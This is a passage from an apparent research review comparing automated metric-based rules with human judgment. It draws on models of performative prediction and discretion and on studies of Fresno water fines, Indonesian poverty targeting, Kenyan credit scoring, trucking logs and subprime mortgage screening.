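Retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upward steeply enough around the best model) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the college example with m at 1, repeated re-estimation takes the weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles near 0.68. With m at 3, students respond so strongly that the weight ends up swinging between roughly 0.87 and 0.13 forever. One year's scores look worthless because everybody gamed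 them, so the college mostly ignores them, and the next year's scores then look excellent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions strongly shape the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

The more recent *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more optimistic about strong feedback. It considers outcomes that depend partly on the current prediction and partly on a "stable signal", which the prediction does not affect. Its example is a video platform, where the stable signal might be a video's quality. The platform shows videos more prominently if it predicts that people will watch them for longer, and that prominence increases how long people watch.

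Suppose watch time equals quality plus twice the current prediction. For a video of quality 1, starting from a prediction of zero, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15, and they keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty, δ, for large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ at 4, the predictions are 0.2, 0.28 and 0.31, and they settle at 0.33. For a video of quality 2, they settle at 0.67. These predictions are far below actual watch times, but they rank the videos correctly. The method works for any positive feedback if the penalty is large enough. Like the college's low weight, the penalty deliberately makes predictions respond less to the data than would seem justified.

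The ranking is less reliable if feedback differs from case to case, which Hardt's equations also allow. If a second video of quality 1 gets no boost from its prediction, it settles at 0.2 and ranks below the first, even though the two are equally good. More fundamentally, a retrained model can only reflect the outcome that somebody chose to record. If people watch some videos for longer because the videos make them angry, that extra watch time is part of the stable signal too. Retraining may therefore repair the link between the inputs and recorded watch time but leave a bad link between watch time and quality unchanged, or even strengthen it. Institutions may still settle for stability for practical reasons. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that stability is easier to certify than optimality and that the main methods for reaching it require only retraining.

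### Combining a metric with a manager's judgment

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models a firm that can pay one bonus based on a metric and another based on a manager's opinion. The metric is distorted because workers can sometimes raise it in ways that do little for the firm. The manager can see what a worker contributed, but a court cannot, so the firm could refuse to pay a bonus it had promised for good work.

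The firm keeps its promise only if the workers' trust is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it:

bonus ≤ (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without trust) ÷ interest rate

Suppose the bonus is $10,000, the interest rate is 10% and trust adds $2,000 a year to profit. Trust is then worth $20,000, so the firm pays the bonus. Now suppose the firm acquires a much better metric. It could manage fairly well on the metric alone, so trust adds only $500 a year and is worth $5,000. Workers realise that the firm would break its promise, and the discretionary bonus stops motivating them.

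A better metric can therefore displace human judgment even where the judgment was more accurate and nobody wanted to remove it. When the metric is poor, the metric and human judgment may instead support each other. A modest bonus on the metric lets the firm promise a smaller discretionary bonus, which is easier to believe, and sometimes the two are profitable together although neither would be alone. The model assumes that the manager and the worker agree about what the worker contributed, and it leaves out favouritism, which was the main problem with discretion in Boston's housing offices.

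### When overrides are scarce

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has one housing place to give in each period. A rule awards it to the needier of two households. The caseworker can see when the other household would benefit more, but can override the rule only a limited number of times.

Let V(t, k) be the total welfare the caseworker can expect to achieve with t periods and k overrides left. An override now brings a gain, Δ, but leaves one fewer for later. The caseworker should use it only if

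Δ ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is what the override would be worth if the caseworker saved it.

The simplest case has two periods and one override. In the second period, a caseworker who still has the override has no reason to save it and will use it for any gain. In the first, the caseworker uses it only if the gain exceeds a threshold equal to the expected gain from waiting. This is the probability that an override will help in the second period multiplied by the average gain when it does. If that probability is one half and the average gain is 10, the threshold is 5. The caseworker will then let the rule stand when an override would gain 4, despite knowing that the rule has picked the wrong household. If gains follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare, about 39% of the worthwhile overrides in the first period fall below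 the threshold.

The size of the stakes doesn't affect how often the caseworker overrides, because if every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be too. Overrides do depend on how gains are distributed, since rare but very large gains make it worth waiting. In one set of simulations, Pokharel and colleagues made improvements much more unequal while keeping the average the same, and the chance of an override in the first period fell from 32% to 20%.

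A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that staff agree with a rule. A cap on overrides can also hide drift, although the model does not include drift. A supervisor who may excuse at most six call-centre agents a week will excuse six whether 20 or 105 of the agents on the list are blameless, so head office cannot detect the change from the number excused.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used no formula, so the researchers inferred the usual practice from household characteristics and counted departures from it as overrides. Among households that would normally have gone to transitional housing, the odds of being sent to an emergency shelter instead were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. This is consistent with rationing, but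 the researchers acknowledge that it also fits the simpler idea that discretion responds to scarcity. They could not observe how much any household gained. The theory also assumes that caseworkers judge those gains correctly, so it cannot show that real overrides improve on the rule.

### The case for binding rules

Discretion can do harm even when officials are careful and unbiased. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that officials who make the best choice at every moment can end up with a worse result than officials who follow a fixed rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Suppose levees would cost $5 million and a flood would do $8 million of damage to any houses built there. Once the houses exist, an official will build the levees, and will be right to. Builders foresee this and put up the houses.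 If the government could credibly refuse to build levees, nobody would build houses there and the government would save the $5 million.

The college in Frankel and Kartik's model has the same problem, since making the best use of this year's scores encourages gaming next year. So does a bank supervisor who gives every weak bank one more chance, a habit the mandatory capital triggers of 1991 were meant to break. In each example, the problem arises because the decision-maker can judge each case on its merits.

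The argument supports commitment, which does not require automation. A government could forbid building on the flood plain and have human inspectors enforce the ban. A software trigger does not commit the government if a minister can switch it off during the next flood. The argument also depends on the rule still being suitable when it is applied.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) makes a cost-based case for rules. A speed limit is a rule because its content is settled before anyone drives, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard because a court settles its meaning afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what the law requires. A rule that cost $900,000 more to write than a standard and saved $90 per case would pay for itself after 10,000 cases. Rules therefore suit common, similar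 situations, and standards suit rare, varied ones.

If the metric's meaning drifts so much that the agency has to rewrite the rule every year, the agency needs 10,000 cases every year to break even. An agency that doesn't rewrite the rule saves the cost of doing so, but the people the rule affects then bear the consequences of its errors.

### Where each result holds

The results in favour of a human reader hold only if the reader wants the right result and has independent information accurate enough to settle the doubtful cases. The officials in both models of bank supervision want the right result, unlike the Soviet ministry officials whose careers depended on good plan figures. These results are strongest when the action helps whoever is in trouble, as a rescue does.

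The results in favour of a rule hold only if the institution can keep to the rule when a different decision looks better, and knows roughly how strongly people will respond. In the college example with m at 3, even a weight of 0.59 would give an average squared error of about 1.26, which is worse than ignoring the scores.

These conditions can hold together because the two groups of models are mostly about different powers. An agency could fix the weight of a manipulable score by rule and still let an official correct a false record or consider facts that the score leaves out. Frankel and Kartik's objection would apply fully only if the official could also decide, case by case, how much the score counts, and partly if applicants could learn to fake the extra facts.

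None of the models includes a case like the hospital examples, where staff discovered that the meaning of a number had changed for reasons unrelated to how people responded to it. The officials and designers in these models may be uncertain about a particular bank or student, but they always know what the number is supposed to measure and how it is produced. Hardt's version with changing conditions comes closest, since retraining can follow a shifting signal, but it still assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to follow. The models do not settle whether people in practice notice when it is the wrong one, or whether they notice sooner than a statistical check would.

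## Experiments that compare automatic rules with human judgment

Experiments can measure how people react when a number triggers a fine or a payment, whereas models rely on assumptions about it. Fresno, California, is the best place to start because the city randomly chose which households would face automated fines.

### Automatic water fines in Fresno

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno has limited summer outdoor watering to three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors enforced the rule in person. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households seem to have broken it at least once, but the city penalised only 0.4% of violations. By then every single-family home had a smart meter that reported its water use every fifteen minutes, so the city could have found nearly all the violations in its own records.

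*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023; final version July 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the city randomly assigned households either to fines triggered by the meter or to the usual inspections. The experiment ran from July to September 2018. The analysis covers 88,904 households, with about 45% under automatic enforcement, 45% under inspectors with the usual fines and 10% under inspectors with lower fines.

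Smart meters cannot distinguish outdoor watering from indoor water use, so the city used a proxy for outdoor watering: use of more than 300 gallons in an hour during hours when watering was banned. Some households in the automatic group had a limit of 500 or 700 gallons instead. Households received a warning for the first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third, though some faced fines of half or a quarter of those amounts.

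The share of households fined rose from 0.1% under inspectors to 14.3% under automatic enforcement. Violations fell by 17%, from 3.7 to 3.1 per household per month, and summer water use fell by about 3%. Water use fell by 6.3% with the 300-gallon limit and full fines.

So the fines served the real goal of saving water as well as improving the metric. Total use fell, and Browne and colleagues found no sign that households had moved their watering to permitted hours. Doing that, or running sprinklers more slowly for longer, could have reduced violations without saving water. The savings also continued in October and November, after the summer restrictions had ended and households no longer needed low readings to avoid fines.

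Gaming probably did little damage because this metric is so close to its goal. A water meter's reading is hard to lower without using less water, whereas a call-centre agent can shorten calls by hanging up on people. The main weakness in Fresno was the 300-gallon limit, because a leak could exceed it, whereas an inspector on the pavement could see whether a sprinkler was running. The researchers counted violations by the same limit, so the trial doesn't show how often fines were wrongful.

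The trial also did not isolate human judgment. Automatic enforcement removed the inspector and raised the detection rate from 0.4% to 100%, and most of the effect probably came from the increase in detection. To separate the two, Fresno would have had to use the meters for everybody and have a person review each violation in one group, as the police officer in Modesto did with red-light photographs.

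### How the scheme ended

The number of customers who called each month to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102%, to about twelve times the level under inspectors. Automatic enforcement led to only 1,747 extra calls of all kinds over the summer, fewer than one for every 20 households in the automatic group. But the city still had to stop issuing penalties for twelve days in August to catch up on its calls, and many residents also called their council members.

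Fresno suspended fines from the day after the trial ended until May 2020. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the limit to 400 gallons and forbid fines based on meter readings, which returned enforcement to the city's inspectors.

The council abandoned a trigger that was saving water, and drift was not the reason. After three months, nobody had shown that the readings had lost their meaning. The episode therefore counts against assuming that automatic penalties fail only when their metrics go bad. They can also fail by enforcing a rule that people had put up with only while nobody enforced it. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, calls strict laws with limited enforcement a possible case of "optimal hypocrisy". Fresno fits that description. It also fits the argument that legislators write rules with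 loose enforcement in mind, since the council loosened the rule once a machine had enforced it.

The complaints restrained automatic enforcement quickly and powerfully, but they were not a very good guide to its mistakes. Some callers said their meters were faulty, which was worth checking. Others worried about their lawns, and most did not understand what the policy was for. Wealthy households and heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra calls, although automatic enforcement cut water use by about the same percentage at every income level. A council that responds to the volume of complaints may protect the people who complain most readily, whether or not they were treated wrongly.

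Some of the anger was about the method of enforcement. Among households that had received a warning, those under automatic enforcement were about 50% more likely to call than those an inspector had caught. Some council members spoke of "Big Brother".

Fresno might have kept much of the benefit with a milder automatic response. Cutting the fines to a half or a quarter made no clear difference to water use. Use had already begun to fall in July, before the city had fined anyone, and it dropped sharply after each notice. The drop after notices is weaker evidence, because a household that uses an unusual amount of water one week will often use less the next week anyway. Browne and colleagues also mention a city that told households they would have broken a planned limit. The limit never took effect, but those households then cut their use by 31%. An automatic letter without an automatic fine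 would at least have let a person decide whether to penalise the household.

### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Somebody had to judge whether 300, 500 or 700 gallons should count as excessive before the meters could act. An earlier experiment by Hartzog, Conti and two colleagues shows how much can depend on such judgments. They gave 52 programmers the same data on a car's exact speed and the speed limits during an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to detect violations and issue mock tickets.

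According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, which quotes the original paper, the number of tickets ranged from zero to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers all had the same readings, so all of this variation came from how they understood the law. A speed limit does not specify when one offence ends and the next begins, because a police officer who stops a car settles that without thinking about it.

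Suppose the limit is 55 miles per hour and a sensor takes a reading every second. A driver does 57 for a minute, slows to 54 for five seconds and then does 57 again for half a minute. Four reasonable programs would give four answers:

| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 90 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 |
| Each stretch above 55, ignoring gaps of less than ten seconds | 1 |
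| Each stretch above 60, to allow a margin | 0 |

Terrain also mattered, because the test car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. A police officer who knew the road could allow for that, but a program can do so only if its programmer has thought of it.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that some of the variation came from a choice between enforcing the letter of the law, which means a ticket for every violation, and its intent, which tolerates minor ones. When asked afterwards, the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own software, except for one who said she would if the program had a back door for her.

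Interpretation of the law had therefore shifted to the programmers who wrote the code, much as Bovens and Zouridis found with Dutch student grants. This shift has an advantage, because anyone with access to the code can see the interpretation and dispute it. Hartzog and his colleagues recommended public standards for enforcement software and open inspection of its code. But a programmer interprets the law once, before any driver has a chance to explain, and in this case the programmers had no legal training.

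The experiment had no human comparison group. Fifty-two police officers watching the same drive might also have disagreed, though they probably would not have written a ticket for every second. The experiment also used only one commute, so it cannot show which program would have best deterred dangerous driving.

### Neighbours against an asset score

A field experiment in Indonesia compared a score with the judgment of people who interpreted the facts for themselves. The government wanted to give cash to poor households, but most of them had no payslips or other records of income. For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to randomly assign 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each, to three ways of choosing who would receive a single payment of about $3.

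In the first group, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as the material of its roof and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula estimated each household's consumption from these facts, and the households with the lowest estimates got the money. In the second group, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, read out the name of each household and asked where its card belonged between "poorest" and "most well-off". The government paid the households at the poor end and promised not to alter the ranking. The third group held the same kind of meeting, but the government then surveyed the households ranked poorest and used the formula to make the final choice.

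The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about their spending. They counted an error when a household spending less than about $2 per person per day got nothing, or when one spending more got paid. The formula made errors on about 30% of households and the meetings on about 33%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Even the formula missed 52% of the poor. Most of the meetings' extra errors involved households near the poverty line, and the meetings were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poor. In simulations of a larger programme that paid about $10 a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the meetings. The difference between the two results was not significant.

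Residents nevertheless much preferred the meetings. Neighbourhoods that decided for themselves made 60% fewer complaints than those with the formula, and their leaders were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Residents in the third group went to the same kind of meeting, but the formula determined the outcome, and they were not significantly more satisfied than people whom nobody had consulted.

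The housing staff in Boston had looked after their friends, but favouritism by local leaders does not explain why the meetings did worse. The error rate was no higher in the half of the meeting neighbourhoods where only leaders could attend. Leaders' relatives were less likely to get on the list through the meetings than under the formula. Perhaps $3 was too little to cheat for. Indonesia's national programme paid about $10 a month for the length of a crisis, which would have been a stronger temptation.

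Fatigue affected the residents' judgments. Meetings lasted about an hour and forty minutes on average, and the order of the cards was random. Residents judged the first households more accurately than the formula did, but got worse as the evening went on. With shorter lists, they might have been more accurate than the formula overall.

Residents defined poverty differently from the formula. They had informal knowledge of their neighbours' spending that the 49 facts did not capture, so they could have ranked households by spending more accurately than they did. Instead, they gave weight to a household's ability to earn, and considered a widow, for example, poorer than other people who spent the same amount. Their lists agreed more closely than the formula's with people's own ratings of how poor they were.

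Some of the "errors" at the meetings were therefore disagreements with the government's measure of poverty. Spending is also a proxy, and a family living on its savings may spend as much as its neighbours while facing a much worse year. But the residents' judgment changed only their own lists, and the experiment included no step for telling the officials who had chosen the measure how residents understood poverty.

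Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Targeting the poor*) later ran a trial in 600 villages that tested an alternative to the asset score and the community meeting, in which people who considered themselves poor had to apply. This approach reached poorer recipients than the asset score did and cost less to run. It uses people's knowledge of their own situation without asking anyone to judge their neighbours.

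### When merchants override the software

Unlike the neighbours in Indonesia, who started without a recommendation, employees at many companies see a decision proposed by software and can override it. The theory is that the employee may know something the software does not. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this theory at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the company's data-driven tool.

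The merchants' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Profit, unlike an asset score or a count of violations, is close to what the retailer wanted, so it is hard to attribute the loss to a disagreement about goals.

But the average combines opposite effects, since overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because a growing product's short sales history is a poor guide to future demand, so a merchant who talks to customers and suppliers can add a lot of useful information. A mature product has a long history that the software can use better than a person can. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for growing products.

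This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether people notice when past data are no longer a good guide. The result is mildly encouraging for human judgment, but only where change was normal. It does not show whether a merchant would notice an unexpected change in a product that had sold steadily for years, and the losses on mature products suggest that merchants often saw changes that were not there.

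### Publishing the rule in Kenya

People can also adapt to a rule, especially if they know what it is. Many lenders in Kenya use data on how applicants use their phones to decide whom to lend to. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that used phone data in a similar way and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to use it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid users if the app classified them as a certain type of person. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app predicted that the user had a high income.

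First, the researchers measured how easily people could change each habit. For example, they offered some participants 12 shillings for each incoming call and others different amounts for sending texts. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such differences between people make test scores less informative.

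The researchers then compared two kinds of rule. The ordinary kind used the habits that best predicted the characteristic before anybody had a reason to change them. The adjusted kind also accounted for how much people would game each habit. To predict income, for example, the ordinary rule deducted about 0.4 cents for every text a person sent. The adjusted rule deducted about 0.1 cents per text and a similar amount for each text sent in the evening, which is a little harder to manipulate.

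Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the exact formula, with a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics:

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rule by 23%, but switching to the adjusted rule at the same time kept the increase to 9.3%. The improvement is clear across all the challenges together, but for income alone the difference could easily be chance. The rules were also weak, with phone habits explaining only about 3% of the differences in people's incomes, so the 23% and 9.3% figures may not carry over to a lender with a more accurate score.

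Even so, the adjusted rule did part of what a human reader might do, which is to discount numbers that are easy to fake, without anyone looking at individual cases. The adjustment also gives an institution that expects gaming less reason to keep its rule secret, and people can object to a decision more effectively if they know how the rule works.

Human judgment was still useful before the rule took effect. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to guess how much Kenyans would change various habits for money. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs of gaming. In simulations, rules based on these guesses did much better than the ordinary rule for one characteristic and about the same for another.

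Retraining worked less well than the adjusted rule. In a simulation with invented data, chosen to make gaming a serious problem, the retrained rule never settled, just as the college's weight on test scores doesn't when students respond strongly. After 1,000 rounds, its squared error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, while the adjusted rule's was about 7. With the habits the researchers had measured in Kenya, retraining came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The retrained rule for intelligence ended up performing worse than it had at the start.

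The adjustment deals only with gaming and assumes that phone habits would otherwise keep the same relationship to income. If a phone company made texting free, people at every income might send more texts, and an adjusted rule would misestimate their incomes just as an ordinary one would.

### Why short trials miss drift

All of these results come from periods that gave a measure little time to change. Fresno's fines ran for three months. The Indonesian government paid its $3 once, and chose the recipients an average of 44 days after the spending survey. Each challenge in Kenya lasted a week. The faulty thyroid alert in Boston, by contrast, declined for more than three years before anyone noticed.

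Drift at that speed would be hard to detect even in a large trial. Suppose the Indonesian asset score became worse by two percentage points a year while the residents' judgment stayed as good as before. After three months, the score would have lost half a point, too little to detect when the standard error of the comparison was 1.7 points. The loss would have taken about twenty months to reach twice the standard error, the usual threshold for a clear result.

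It is also hard to predict how a longer trial would have turned out. Browne and colleagues expect that permanent fines would have saved more water, because households would have had time to buy sprinkler timers or replace their lawns. But people would also have had more time to learn how to cheat, and keeping a rule secret may only delay this. Participants in Kenya who had not seen the formula changed their habits in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. However, Björkegren and colleagues also describe a swindler who studied a real lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its secret rule and took $30,000 in a day. A one-week challenge would not have exposed that weakness. Asset scores face the same risk if the government uses them repeatedly, and the researchers list Indonesian census questions among the measures that people have tried to game.

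Randomly assigning households creates another problem. If human readers help to restrain drift, they do so by getting bad rules changed, and a changed rule applies to everyone. If an inspector in Fresno had found that the 300-gallon limit was catching leaks, the city would presumably have raised it for the automatic group too, and the trial would have shown no advantage for inspectors. A proper test would randomly assign whole offices or cities to automatic or human decisions, measure the real goal separately every year and record how long each took to find and correct its faults. Fresno's council did change its rule after less than a year, but there was no other city to compare it with.

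## Before-and-after studies in trucking, lending and welfare

Official records often cover a much longer period than an experiment. If a metric starts to carry more weight in decisions partway through, researchers can compare the periods before and after, as long as somebody also recorded what the metric stands in for. US regulators count truck crashes as well as driving hours, and mortgage records show who defaulted as well as each borrower's credit score. In Colombia, researchers can check the government's poverty score against independent household surveys.

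The drawback of before-and-after studies is that several things tend to change at once. When a metric gains more influence over decisions, someone may lose the chance to use judgment, but the people being measured also have a stronger reason to reach the number they need, and the institution may disclose its formula. Any of these changes can weaken the proxy, but only a decline caused by the loss of judgment would support the idea that human interpretation had kept it reliable.

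### Electronic logs for truck drivers

US law limits how long truck drivers may work, to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes involve a fatigued driver. Recorded hours are a proxy for fatigue, which an officer at the roadside cannot measure. Drivers used to write their hours in paper logbooks, so a driver could record two hours of waiting at a warehouse as rest, or leave out the last half hour of a trip. On 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation began to require an electronic logging device in nearly all large trucks. The device monitors working hours and is hard to manipulate. The department had estimated that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

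Officers still stop trucks, check the logs and decide what to do about them, so the device does not trigger fines automatically. Drivers lost leeway because they could no longer adjust the record before an officer read it.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small carriers with large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. Anything else that changed in late 2017, such as the weather, should have affected both groups. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the researchers used eight large carriers as the control group and examined four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, frequent lane changes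 and following too closely.

Some of the fall in hours violations could reflect fewer paperwork errors. Heavy Duty Trucking notes that most earlier citations were for "form and manner" faults in the logs, which virtually disappeared. But the three researchers also counted intentional violations separately, such as falsifying a log or driving past the daily limit. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, they reported that officers found intentional violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate. The share fell to 8.0% during light enforcement and to 6.0% after penalties rose in April 2018. It then levelled off, probably because officers inspect any one driver so rarely that some drivers still find it worth breaking the rules.

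The same article compares average weekly counts in 2017 and 2018:

| Carriers | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

These are raw changes, so the 43.4% rise does not account for what happened at large carriers. The published estimate is lower, at 26%. University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* adds that crashes rose by 9% at carriers with two to 20 trucks. Small carriers may have had more trucks on the road in 2018, so the researchers also accounted for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers. They concluded that crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. There is therefore stronger evidence that the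 promised improvement did not appear than that the roads became more dangerous.

Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, which probably explains the speeding. A driver who recorded 11 hours at the wheel but actually drove for 12, at an average of 60 miles per hour, would cover 720 miles. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, the driver would have to average more than 65 miles per hour. Small carriers also find it harder to adapt. A large carrier's driver can leave a trailer at a warehouse and collect another, while a small carrier's driver often has to wait for the unloading, which uses up part of the working day.

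The logs therefore recorded hours more accurately but may have become a worse guide to safety. A driver with a clean log in 2018 was more likely to have kept to the limits on hours than one with a clean log in 2016, but was perhaps also in more of a hurry. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for switching from an offence that the authorities monitor to one they don't.

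CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who disputed the results on speeding but not those on crashes. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. He thought that carriers had bought systems that report a truck's speed along with its hours, and that drivers slowed down because somebody at the office could see their speed. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but an industry total can fall while speeding rises among owner-operators. His "before" period also includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force.

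According to *DOT*, a FreightWaves article on the Department of Transportation's report to Congress, the share of inspections with an hours violation fell by about a third between December 2017 and December 2021. But the department could not isolate the effect on safety, because the hours rules changed in 2020, the pandemic led to exemptions, and a new database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations came into use.

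Of the three possible explanations, stronger incentives fit this case best. The limits were public all along, and officers kept their discretion. But an hour over the limit became much harder to hide, so each legal hour became more valuable to a driver paid by the mile. Drivers also lost some room for judgment, since a false entry may sometimes have covered a sensible decision, such as driving another twenty minutes to reach a safe place to park. But employers could exploit the same leeway. FreightWaves reports that drivers told the department the devices had stopped dispatchers from pressing them to break the limits.

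The regulator has since shown interest in giving drivers back some flexibility. *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, describes two pilot programmes that will study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. The agency has also withdrawn a proposal to fit heavy vehicles with speed limiters, which would have restrained the speeding that the logs seem to have encouraged. It argued that trucks moving more slowly than surrounding traffic are a hazard.

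### Mortgage lenders and soft information

In trucking, the people being measured changed their behaviour, but in the US market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit histories), the more important change was among the people who read the metric. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied loans from 1997 to 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised, or sold on to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

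A lender can see an applicant's credit score at almost no cost. Soft information costs more, because a loan officer has to interview the applicant or study the file. The officer may learn that the applicant's job is at risk, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Suppose this work costs $300 per applicant and prevents an average of $1,000 in losses. A bank that keeps all its loans gains $700 per applicant. A lender that sells 80% of its loans bears only a fifth of the losses, so it spends $300 to save $200 and loses $100 per applicant.

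Investors who buy loans cannot verify what the loan officer learned. If they took the lender's word and paid more for carefully screened loans, the lender could sell them bad loans at the higher price. They therefore pay according to what they can check, mainly the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, which leaves the lender no reason to find out anything else.

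As a result, the same credit score describes a different group of borrowers. Suppose 100 applicants share a low score. A loan officer would turn away 20 of them, and ten of those would default if they got loans. Four of the other 80 would default. A bank that screens applicants lends only to the 80 and has a default rate of 5%. A lender that looks only at the score lends to all 100 and has a default rate of 14%. The applicants are the same and nobody has gamed the score, but a statistical model fitted to the bank's loans will predict a default rate of 5% for both lenders.

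Rajan and colleagues found both changes this account predicts. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates also became more uniform among borrowers with the same score, and did so faster at low scores, where soft information matters most. Defaults became harder to predict, which counts against the alternative explanation that lenders relied more on credit scores because the scores had become more accurate.

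Defaults did become harder to predict. The researchers fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. The errors then grew, even when the researchers refitted the model each year on all the earlier loans:

| Loans from | Error with the 1997–2000 model | Error with yearly refitting |
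|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 percentage points | 8.3 percentage points |
| 2006 | 25.5 percentage points | 15.1 percentage points |

Retraining removed only about two-fifths of the error, probably because each new version was still trained partly on data from years when lenders had screened more carefully, while screening kept declining.

Falling house prices contributed to defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006, but they cannot explain the errors for loans from 2004 and before, because national house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. Rajan and colleagues also told the model how house prices in each state would change over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. Even with this information and yearly refitting, about half of the error remained.

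The pattern of the errors also suggests a loss of soft information. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits. From 2003, they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets, where a loan officer's enquiries would have mattered most. When the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly, the average error was close to zero.

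The evidence is indirect. Nobody recorded how many interviews loan officers conducted or what they learned. The researchers also did not know how much each lender securitised, so they could not check whether the lenders that sold the most loans screened the least. For loans from 2001 and 2002, the errors were about the same with and without full documentation, although the theory predicts a difference.

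*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), a related study by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Loans to borrowers with scores of 620 or more were easier to sell. Among poorly documented loans that lenders had sold, those just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below, even though the borrowers were nearly alike and those with the higher scores should have been very slightly less likely to default. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened less carefully where they expected an easy sale.

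Bubb and Kaufman challenged this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They argued that lenders took the 620 cutoff from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, and screened more carefully below it whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Their data supported this explanation over the one based on ease of sale. If they are right, the jump at 620 does not show that securitisation caused careless lending. Both sides accept that lenders looked harder at applicants just below the cutoff and that those applicants defaulted less than those just above it. They disagree mostly about why lenders used less judgment above the cutoff, rather than whether that judgment was useful.

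Lost judgment is therefore the best explanation for the mortgage results. No formula became public, and the main change in incentives was that lenders had less reason to look beyond the score. No rule stopped them from interviewing applicants, so they were formally as free to use their judgment as before. This is the clearest evidence so far that human interpretation kept a proxy close to what it stood for. Nobody had to notice or report drift for this to happen, because lenders turned away bad risks who had acceptable scores, which made the scores look more predictive than they were. Any institution that tests a metric while people are still screening cases, and then removes those people, risks overestimating the metric in the same way.

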